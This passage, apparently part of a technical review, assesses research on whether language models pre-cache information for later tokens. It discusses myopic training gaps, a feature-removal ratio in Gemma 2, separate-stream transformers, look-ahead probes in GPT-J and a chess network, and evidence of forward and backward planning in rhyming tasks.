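| Ordinary loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Myopia gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. Their evidence is the difference in loss, and they do not report judging the coherence of stories the two kinds of network wrote. Still, the gap in loss is more than six times GPT-2's and needs an explanation.

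Network size is unlikely to be the explanation if the Pythia trend continues in smaller networks, because the smaller network should then have the smaller gap. But Wu and colleagues saw the trend only in networks with at least 70 million weights, and the TinyStories network has fewer than 1 million, not counting the vectors for tokens and positions. Its four layers also limit how much it can compute from raw tokens at the point of prediction. The two-layer networks in the sine task had the same limitation, and their myopia gap was very large.

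The kind of text may also matter. Children's stories mention the same few characters and objects repeatedly, so a network can often predict a word by finding where it occurred before. If web passages repeat themselves less within 64 tokens, preparing for later tokens would help less on web text. Training one network on both kinds of text would test this.

The TinyStories networks also trained for a much shorter time. Myopic networks might learn more slowly, in which case a longer run would narrow the gap, but a longer run could also widen it. The ordinary networks' losses varied about five times as much between seeds as the myopic networks' did, possibly because some ordinary networks were still learning a useful circuit when training stopped.

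### Where the two methods block the gradient

The two versions of myopic training also differ in a way that could enlarge the TinyStories gap. Wu and colleagues let losses at later positions train the key and value matrices. If Rofin and colleagues' code follows their description, each position's loss trains these matrices only through that position's attention to itself.

When a position attends to itself, it provides little useful training signal for the key and value matrices. The position gains little from its own value, because its residual stream already contains the same information. Its key can learn only to raise or lower the attention it gives itself relative to earlier positions. Neither matrix directly learns to produce keys that later positions can match or values that they can use.

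In a story that begins "Lily lost her ball" and continues with "Then" a few words later, the network should attend to the name to predict "she" or "Lily". Under Wu and colleagues' method, the loss after "Then" can train the key matrix to make names easy to find and the value matrix to pass on who the character is, provided that the vector at "Lily" already contains this information. Under the stricter method, the later position can still learn to look for whatever keys names happen to have and to interpret the values it receives, but no later prediction has improved those keys and values.

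This could remove breadcrumbs as well as pre-caching. A feature learned for the current prediction is of no use at a later position if the network cannot learn to find it from there. The TinyStories gap would then reflect both the loss of preparation and poorly trained attention.

The handicap may still be modest. Random matrices preserve much of the information in a vector, and the myopic networks with tied weights solved the Majority task perfectly. But that task is an easy test of this, because the network only has to average earlier tokens evenly, without selecting among them.

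Both methods are legitimate versions of myopic training. Wu and colleagues say they chose to count the key and value matrices as part of the later position's computation. One can equally count them as part of the earlier position's computation, in which case myopic training should not update them using losses from later positions. The choice determines what the gap measures, so the figures of 0.12 and 0.76 are not directly comparable.

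Two further experiments would show how much the choice of method matters. One is to train the TinyStories network with Wu and colleagues' method and see how far the gap shrinks. The other is to train a TinyStories network that sees only the current token. If its loss were close to 3.29, the myopic networks would hardly be using earlier tokens, and poor attention would be a likely reason. GPT-2's myopic network was far from that extreme. Until someone runs these tests, the gap of 0.76 is weak evidence about how much language models in general depend on preparation, although the method is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

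### Which features later losses trained

Rofin and colleagues also looked for features that depend on preparation in the TinyStories networks. They used a standard language-processing program to label each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and its grammatical role, such as subject or object, and kept the ten most common labels of each kind. Their last feature was a token's position in the original story, from 0 for the first token to 1 for the last. Because each training sequence starts at a random point in its story, the network can't determine this from the token's position in the sequence and has to use clues in the text, such as "once upon a time".

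Probes recovered nearly all the features about equally well from ordinary and myopic networks. The researchers also measured the influence of each part of the gradient at positions 30 to 39 of the ordinary networks. For parts of speech and grammatical roles, direct learning had significantly more influence than pre-caching in all four layers. The networks evidently do not need the losses on later tokens to learn simple syntax.

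A probe can often guess a word's part of speech from the word itself, since "the" is an article and "ball" is usually a noun. Even a network with random weights preserves the identity of the current token. Grammatical roles depend more on context, but they also help to predict the next word, since a verb, for instance, is likely after a subject. Training to reduce the current loss can therefore produce both kinds of feature.

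For position in the story, pre-caching had more influence than direct learning in the second and third layers, and less in the first. In the fourth and last layer, where pre-caching is impossible, direct learning had barely more influence (p = 0.049). The researchers also saw a transition during training, when pre-caching began to affect the feature. They suggest that a circuit involving the feature was forming then.

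Position in the story may be worth computing in advance because it changes slowly and is hard to infer from a few words. Once the model can tell from one token that the story is ending, it can use that information at every later token. But the feature also helps the current prediction, since endings and beginnings use different words. The result therefore shows that later losses can contribute most of a feature's training even when the current loss could have trained it too.

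The influence figures come from ordinary networks, so they can't show that a network needs pre-caching to learn position in the story. When later losses are available, they may train a feature that the current loss alone would have trained more slowly. This one feature is also unlikely to account for a gap of 0.76. If the myopic networks have learned the grammar about as well as the ordinary ones, something else must make their predictions so much worse. Rofin and colleagues' list of features leaves out obvious candidates, such as which character a pronoun refers to or which word followed the current one the last time it appeared.

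### What preparation costs the current prediction

Preparing for later tokens could leave a model less capacity for predicting the current one. Wu and colleagues estimate this effect in GPT-2 with their local myopia bonus. The locally myopic network, which does not have to prepare for later tokens, reached a loss of 3.26, compared with 3.28 under ordinary training, an improvement of only 0.02. They conclude that ordinary training involves no significant trade-off between the current prediction and later ones.

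Preparation appears to help later predictions several times more than it harms the current one. The myopia gap is the benefit minus the harm, so a gap of 0.12 and a harm of 0.02 would put the benefit at about 0.14. This figure is rough, because the exact calculation would measure the harm in a myopic network, and Wu and colleagues measured it in the ordinary one. They also report a single loss for each network without a measure of variation, so the 0.02 could be partly chance. The harm could also be larger than 0.02, because it is defined by the best possible weights for the current prediction, which the second network may not have found.

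Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could switch to the locally myopic network for especially important tokens, or near the end of a text, where there is little left to prepare for. If the gain is only 0.02, switching would rarely be worthwhile.

By contrast, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) argue in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* that predicting the next token and storing information for later positions compete when the same vectors have to do both. They designed a transformer that largely separates the two jobs. The network receives the same extra token after every text token and makes its prediction there. Later positions can attend to all earlier text tokens, but only to the 64 most recent extra tokens.

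The vectors at text tokens thus serve mainly as memory, and those at extra tokens serve mainly to make predictions, but the separation is incomplete. An extra token attends to the text token before it, so the current loss still shapes the text token's vector, and later positions can still attend to recent extra tokens. Both kinds of token also use the same weights, so a circuit learned for one can run at the other.

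The extra tokens almost double the amount of computation, which could improve predictions by itself. Monea and colleagues therefore built a control called Delayed State. It also has an extra token after every text token, but later positions use the extra token as their lasting memory, so the same vector is again used both to predict the next token and to store information for later. The control performs as much computation as the network with separate streams and keeps about as much in memory. They trained all the networks on 20 billion tokens of educational web pages, in sequences of 4,096 tokens.

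| Weights | Standard | Delayed State | Separate streams | Delayed State minus separate streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 | 0.021 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 | 0.020 |

Compared with the standard transformer, separate streams lower the loss by 0.042 in the smallest model and 0.068 in the largest. Their advantage over Delayed State, which also has the extra computation, stays at about 0.02 at every model size. The growth therefore comes from the extra computation, and these experiments give no evidence that combining the two jobs raises the loss more in larger models. Monea and colleagues emphasise the growing advantage over the standard transformer and expect it to keep growing in larger models.

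An advantage of 0.02 is small but worth having. Doubling the standard transformer from 831 million to 1.678 billion weights lowered its loss by 0.079, about four times as much. Most results come from a single training run per network, but Monea and colleagues repeated one comparison with three seeds, using the 131-million-weight networks and half as much text. The advantage over Delayed State was 0.015, and they calculated a 0.0017 probability of a difference at least that large arising by chance.

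Extra memory does not explain the advantage either. In another control, later positions could attend to every text token and every extra token, which roughly doubled the stored memory. This control still did worse than separate streams at every network size, by 0.008 in the smallest network and by 0.019 to 0.025 in the others.

A reversed design also assigns the two jobs to different tokens, but it predicts at the text token and keeps the extra token as lasting memory. It did worse than the original design for every length of the temporary memory, and much worse when that memory was short. Performance therefore depends on how the network divides the jobs as well as whether it divides them, so part of the 0.02 could come from a more favourable order of computation.

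This 0.02 and Wu and colleagues' local myopia bonus measure different things. The bonus is the improvement in the current prediction when the stored information is unchanged. Separate streams can also improve the stored information, because the vectors that hold it no longer have to produce a prediction. They could therefore have gained more than the bonus even if preparation harmed the current prediction very little. The experiments also differ in text, sequence length and amount of training. The only conclusion the two results share is that any conflict between the jobs is small in models of this size.

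Separate streams slow down text generation by only 6% to 10%, but training them requires 1.7 to 2 times as much computation per token as training a standard transformer. Monea and colleagues compared the two designs at equal training computation. The standard transformer had the lower loss at small amounts of computation, by 0.045 at the smallest. The losses were equal at about $2.1 \times 10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and separate streams had the lower loss by 0.020 at the largest amount.

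### Whether the two gradients compete

To find out why separate streams help, Monea and colleagues compared the gradients from current and later losses. For the weights as used at a source position p in step i, they divided the length of the gradient from the loss k steps later by the length of the gradient from the current loss:

$$r(p,k) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_p}\ell_{i+k}\rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_p}\ell_i\rVert}$$

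A ratio of 0.05 would mean that a later loss affects the weights one twentieth as strongly as the current loss. The reported ratios are averages over 8,000 source positions from 1,000 documents, for losses up to 512 steps ahead. In the network with separate streams, text tokens had a higher ratio than positions in the standard transformer at every distance, and extra tokens had a lower one. The design therefore directs the training signals from current and later losses to different tokens.

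However, the ratio can rise without any increase in the gradient from later losses. Suppose that in the standard transformer, the gradient from the current loss has a length of 2 and the gradient from a later loss has a length of 0.1, giving a ratio of 0.05. If moving the prediction to the extra token halves the current loss's gradient at the text token, the ratio rises to 0.10, even though the later loss's gradient still has a length of 0.1.

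The length of a gradient also does not show whether two gradients compete. The gradients of the current loss and a later loss help each other if they push the weights in the same direction, and conflict if they push in opposing directions. Measuring the angle between them in the standard transformer would test the hypothesis more directly.

Monea and colleagues also tested how much the trained networks depend on their lasting memory by restricting it to the 64 most recent entries. The loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the network with separate streams as in Delayed State. The text tokens in the network with separate streams evidently store more information that is useful over long distances, or the network has learned to rely on them more. Towards the end of the documents, this ratio fell with model size, from about 2.0 in the smallest model to 1.3 in the largest.

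These experiments measured losses and gradients, not individual features, but their design would be well suited to finding features that do not help the current prediction. If pre-caching produces these features, probes should find them more clearly at the text tokens than at the extra tokens. If they come mostly from shared weights, they should also appear at the extra tokens, where later positions can use them only briefly.

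## Whether features that serve later tokens amount to planning

Myopic training shows how much a language model depends on preparing for later tokens overall, but not which features it prepares. Even finding such a feature would not show that the model plans, because planning is separate from both look-ahead and later use. Look-ahead means that a probe can partly predict later tokens from the vector at a single position. Later use means that the model's later predictions depend on a feature stored at that position. Planning means that the model settles on something to write later and chooses the words in between to lead up to it.

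A probe is enough to establish look-ahead. Researchers can establish later use only by changing the feature and checking whether later predictions change. Establishing planning also requires checking whether the words leading up to the new goal change to suit it.

### Removing features from Gemma 2

Measuring influence requires repeating a whole training run, which takes too much compute for a large language model. Rofin and colleagues therefore devised a ratio, Q, that can be computed from the finished model alone. They calculated it for features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

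The researchers took their candidate features from an existing sparse autoencoder with 16,384 directions, trained on the vectors at layer 15. The autoencoder rebuilds each vector as a sum of these directions, each multiplied by an activation that is usually zero. To remove a feature, they set its activation to zero and replaced the original vector in the model with the rebuilt one.

For each feature, they collected varied texts that strongly activate it and removed the feature at the token where it was most active. They then compared the model's predictions over the next ten tokens with and without this removal. The text was the same in both runs, so later predictions could change only through attention to the altered position.

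They measured each change by its KL divergence, which is zero for two identical sets of probabilities and grows as they differ. If $d_j$ is the change in the prediction of token j after the removal of feature w at position i, then

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Suppose that removing a feature at an opening bracket changes the prediction of the next token by 0.02. It changes the predictions of the three tokens after that by 0.01, 0.03 and 0.20, the last of which is the closing bracket, and has no effect on later ones. These later changes add up to 0.24, so Q is 0.24 / 0.02 = 12. Because Q uses the sum of the later changes, a feature that changed all ten predictions equally would have a Q of 9. A Q of 1 means that the next prediction changes as much as all the later ones together.

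Rofin and colleagues excluded features whose removal had little effect on any prediction, leaving 14,565. Their Q values, averaged over several texts, ranged from 0.002 to 13,710.8. Many features at both extremes respond to computer code. Those with the lowest values include features for stylesheet references and compiler directives, but also one for French pronouns and one for the article "An". A low Q makes sense for "An", which signals that the next word probably starts with a vowel sound but gives much less information about the words after it. Those with the highest values include features for class definitions, control flow, function calls, software licences and colons.

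To check this pattern across all the features, the researchers had a language model sort them by their automatically generated descriptions. A feature counted as formal if its description related to code, mathematics, syntax or text structure. The standard deviation of the logarithm of Q was 1.63 ± 0.03 for formal features and 1.23 ± 0.02 for the rest, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of about 5.1 in Q for formal features and about 3.4 for the others.

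Rofin and colleagues take this wider spread as a sign that tasks such as parsing code need pre-caching. But a wider spread does not mean a higher average, and formal features are also more common among those that affect almost nothing beyond the next token. Code may contain more extreme cases because some of its tokens are almost certain and others, such as the names of new variables, are very hard to predict.

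The researchers also tested the link by steering. For each feature, they had the model write 64 passages of 20 tokens without a prompt, while adding ten times the feature's direction to the residual stream at every token. Features with a high Q led to more code and punctuation than average, but features with a low Q did not. When the researchers divided the features by how much code they produced, the spread of Q was 1.479 in the upper half and 1.428 in the lower half, a much smaller difference than the one based on descriptions. Dividing them by punctuation gave 1.519 and 1.351. Steering gives the labels some independent support because it does not rely on the descriptions, but it shows only what kind of text a feature promotes, not why the model learned it.

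### How far Q can be trusted

Q becomes very large when removing a feature hardly changes the next prediction. In the bracket example, if the next prediction changed by 0.0001 instead of 0.02, Q would rise from 12 to 2,400, even though later predictions would depend on the feature just as much. One such text can also dominate an average. If nine texts give a Q of 1 and a tenth gives 10,000, the average is about 1,001.

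The highest values in Gemma 2 look like results of this kind. Even if a typical formal feature had a Q of 1, a value of 13,710.8 would be almost six standard deviations above it on the logarithmic scale. That would be extremely unlikely among 14,565 features if the researchers' fitted bell curve were accurate at the extremes. A more stable measure would be the later changes as a share of all changes. In the bracket example, this share is 92%, or 99.96% with the smaller effect on the next token.

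The method of removing features may also have affected the measurements. The vector a sparse autoencoder rebuilds differs from the original even before anyone removes a feature. If the comparison run used the original vector, some of the measured change would come from this difference. The researchers describe the procedure as effectively subtracting the feature, which is accurate only if the difference is small or both runs contain it.

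Q also gives only limited evidence of how the model learned a feature. Rofin and colleagues present it as an estimate of the ratio between the influence of pre-caching and that of direct learning, but they caution that it applies only to the region around the finished model, not to the whole training run. A feature that now mostly affects later tokens would have a high Q even if the model learned it early in training because it helped the current prediction.

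The ratio leaves out circuit sharing, because that signal bypasses the vector from which the researchers remove the feature. In Othello, sharing seemed to contribute more than pre-caching to the features for discs that did not affect the legal moves. A feature in Gemma 2 could therefore have a high Q even if the model learned it mainly through weights it needed at other positions.

Even the claim about the finished model depends on a doubtful step in the proof. The proof starts from the influence of each part of the gradient, which one can write as

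$$I_c = \Delta\, w^{\top} K g_c, \qquad K = JJ^{\top}$$

In this formula, w is the feature's direction, and Δ is the difference between the feature's present value and its final one. $g_c$ is the push on the vector from either the current loss or the later losses. Training changes only the weights, so it moves the vector indirectly. The matrix J describes how each number in the vector responds to each weight, and K converts the push into the vector's movement after the weights change.

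The proof then factors out the matrix product as if it were an ordinary number and cancels it when dividing one influence by the other. This is valid for every push only if w is an eigenvector of K, meaning that multiplying w by K changes its length but keeps it on the same line. Otherwise, pushes in other directions can also move the feature, and the cancellation leaves them out.

An invented example with vectors of two numbers shows how large the error can be. Let

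$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so that the feature is simply the first number. Suppose the current loss pushes the vector by (1, 0) and the later losses push it by (1, −2). Both pushes change the first number by 1, so the shortcut gives a ratio of 1. But K converts the pushes into movements of (2, 1) and (0, −3). The later losses do not move the feature at all, and the true ratio is 0. The shortcut would be exact for the direction (1, 1), which is an eigenvector of this matrix.

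Rofin and colleagues give no reason to expect a sparse autoencoder's directions to be eigenvectors of K, and K varies from text to text. The proof also assumes that the model predicts the data perfectly and that the intervention is small, but the experiment removed each feature where it was most active.

These problems affect what Q implies about training, but they matter less for whether later predictions use a feature. The experiment found that removing some features at one token changes Gemma 2's later predictions far more than its prediction of the next token, and this result does not depend on the proof.

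### Why look-ahead is weak evidence for preparation

The best-known evidence for look-ahead comes from *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023). After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the language model GPT-J continues with "New" and then "York". *Future Lens* tests whether "York" can already be recovered from the vector at "in". One method trains linear maps to predict later tokens from a single vector. Another inserts the vector into a separate run of the same model, after a prompt trained to bring out what the vector contains.

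The trained prompt recovered GPT-J's later predictions with up to about 48% accuracy. A baseline that relied on how often tokens follow one another scored 20.1% for the token after the next. However, the researchers used only texts where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly, and accuracy depended on its confidence in that prediction, ranging from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. Many of the successes may therefore be fixed phrases such as "New York", in which knowing the next token makes the one after it much easier to predict.

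Moving the vector into another run shows that it contains information about later tokens that the model's own layers can use. But GPT-J may not have relied on that vector in the original text, where later positions could also attend to "Madison Square Garden" itself.

Wu and colleagues proposed two possible explanations for look-ahead, pre-caching and breadcrumbs. To compare them in Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead and found the directions in the residual stream that each map relied on most. They measured how closely each feature's direction matched those directions. If pre-caching were behind look-ahead, features with a high Q should match best. Instead, the correlation between Q and closeness of match was negative for every map, so features with a high Q contributed less than those that mainly affect the next token.

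Rofin and colleagues call this "strong evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis" and conclude that look-ahead does not come from implicit planning. The result fits the breadcrumbs hypothesis, since a feature that helps the model predict "New" also helps a linear map predict "York".

But a linear map may miss information that the model can use only after further processing. The map receives only one vector, whereas the model can combine a stored feature with later tokens. In Conditioned Majority, for example, the record "the preceding token is A" is weak evidence about the output until attention collects such records from many positions. Similarly, a feature for an open bracket in Gemma 2 could be essential for predicting the closing bracket without indicating how many tokens away that bracket is.

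The results for GPT-J support this reply. Pal and colleagues found that the trained prompt outperformed the best alternative by an average of 24.8%, which suggests that linear maps leave much of the information unused. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the run with the trained prompt also received the actual tokens in between. But the model also has those tokens when it makes its later predictions, so the trained prompt better matches the conditions under which the model would use prepared information.

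The negative correlation is good evidence that linear look-ahead can arise without pre-caching. It is weaker evidence for the breadcrumbs hypothesis as a whole, which predicts a small myopia gap, because the test does not measure how much preparation improves the model's own predictions. A more direct test would train an ordinary and a myopic network on the same text and compare how well later tokens can be predicted from each network's vectors. If they could be predicted equally well from both, breadcrumbs would be enough to explain the look-ahead.

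### Future moves in a chess network

Researchers have found chess networks that represent future moves and use them to choose the current one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, without its usual search program. The network is a transformer with one token position for each of the 64 squares. It takes a single board state as input and outputs a probability for each possible move.

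The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a weaker version does not. In each puzzle, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. The researchers then used activation patching, which copies part of the network's internal state from one run into another. They took the vector for one square from a run on a slightly altered board and put it into the run on the original board.

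Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect of any other square averaged only 0.55, excluding the first move's landing square and the square that the researchers had altered. Cutting a single attention link that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy.

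Together these results are strong evidence that the network takes a future move into account when it chooses the current one. Representing the future move helps the current prediction, because the current answer depends on it. Leela processes every board separately, and its squares can attend to each other in both directions, so it cannot store information during one move's prediction for use in the next. The network therefore learned to represent the future move from the loss on the current one. Finding a representation of the future does not show that the training signal came from later predictions.

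*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that the same network considers moves as far ahead as the seventh, as well as several alternative lines of play. The probe's accuracy for the seventh move was low, but higher than on a random network.

Leela can also find a winning move and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Leela still represented the future moves of the correct line in these puzzles, and patching those representations still affected the output. Steering Leela away from its preference for safe play recovered the correct move in 71.7% of the cases. Because a network can look several moves ahead without acting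 on the result, evidence of planning has to include its final output.

### Choosing a word and leading up to it

In language models, a further question is whether a later word shapes the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that predicting later tokens with a probe is not enough to show this. If a model is counting in even numbers, a probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but counting does not require a plan. They say a model is planning only if it has a representation of a later word or idea that causes it both to write that word or idea (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning).

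According to Hanna and Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic provided the first evidence of this kind in a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the word. Changing such representations altered both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it, as one would expect if the model had chosen the rhyme first. Claude is a closed model, so outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on it.

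Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same behaviour in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In their simplest task, the model had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". It could choose correctly between "a" and "an" only if it had already worked out that the next noun was "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

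To find out how the models did this, the researchers used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a feed-forward network's output from its input instead of rebuilding a vector. They found features for words like "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero lowered the probability of "an" in cases the model had answered correctly, and multiplying them by five raised it in cases the model had answered wrongly. The effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other features fixed, so the features for the planned noun seem to act mainly through separate features for the article.

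This satisfies both conditions, but only over a distance of one word. It also shows why planning differs from preparing for later tokens. The feature for "accountant" helps predict the next token, "an", so the current loss can train it directly. The same is true of any feature that represents a goal, at positions where it affects the next word. A stored rhyme that changed nothing until the end of the line would be better evidence for pre-caching, but it would not be backward planning.

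The Qwen-3 models seem to handle rhymes roughly that way. The 14-billion-weight model completed about 60% of couplets with a correct rhyme. When the researchers suppressed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. The later rhyme therefore depends on features at the end of the first line.

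To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original second lines and from those written under steering, then had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each, so the lines written under steering did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones. The models appear to start the second line with little information about how it will end. Near the end of that line, attention retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line. The largest model had a few features for specific words, such as one for "night" that was active before it wrote "in the night", but these occurred in only a small minority of couplets.

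Look-ahead and later use also don't always occur together within the same task. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the vector at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The probes did well on the largest models of three families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. On general text, by contrast, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies.

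The researchers then replaced the vector at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at layer 33 switched 63% of the completions to the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, although probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Those two models continued to depend on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B this dependence moved to the line break at around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of the completions switched.

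The main comparison used only five pairs of couplets, and the 95% interval for the 63% figure is 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other models is still large enough to be convincing. Changing a vector at the line break changes a word several tokens later, so the experiment shows that later tokens use information from the line break. It is not evidence of backward planning, because it measured only whether the rhyme changed and not whether the rest of the line adapted to it.

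Planning depends partly on model size. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improved with size within the Qwen-3 family, and that forward planning developed first. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that the myopia gap grows with model size. But Gemma-3-27B uses the rhyme at the line break and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, so architecture or training data must also matter.

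Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model needs a different way of working back from its goal for each kind of task, and may first use up simpler ways to lower its loss. They add that ordinary training may reduce the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies "an" before "accountant" even if the model predicted "a". Reinforcement learning on the model's own text would expose it to the consequences of such mistakes. Comparing backward planning in the same model before and after such training would test this explanation.
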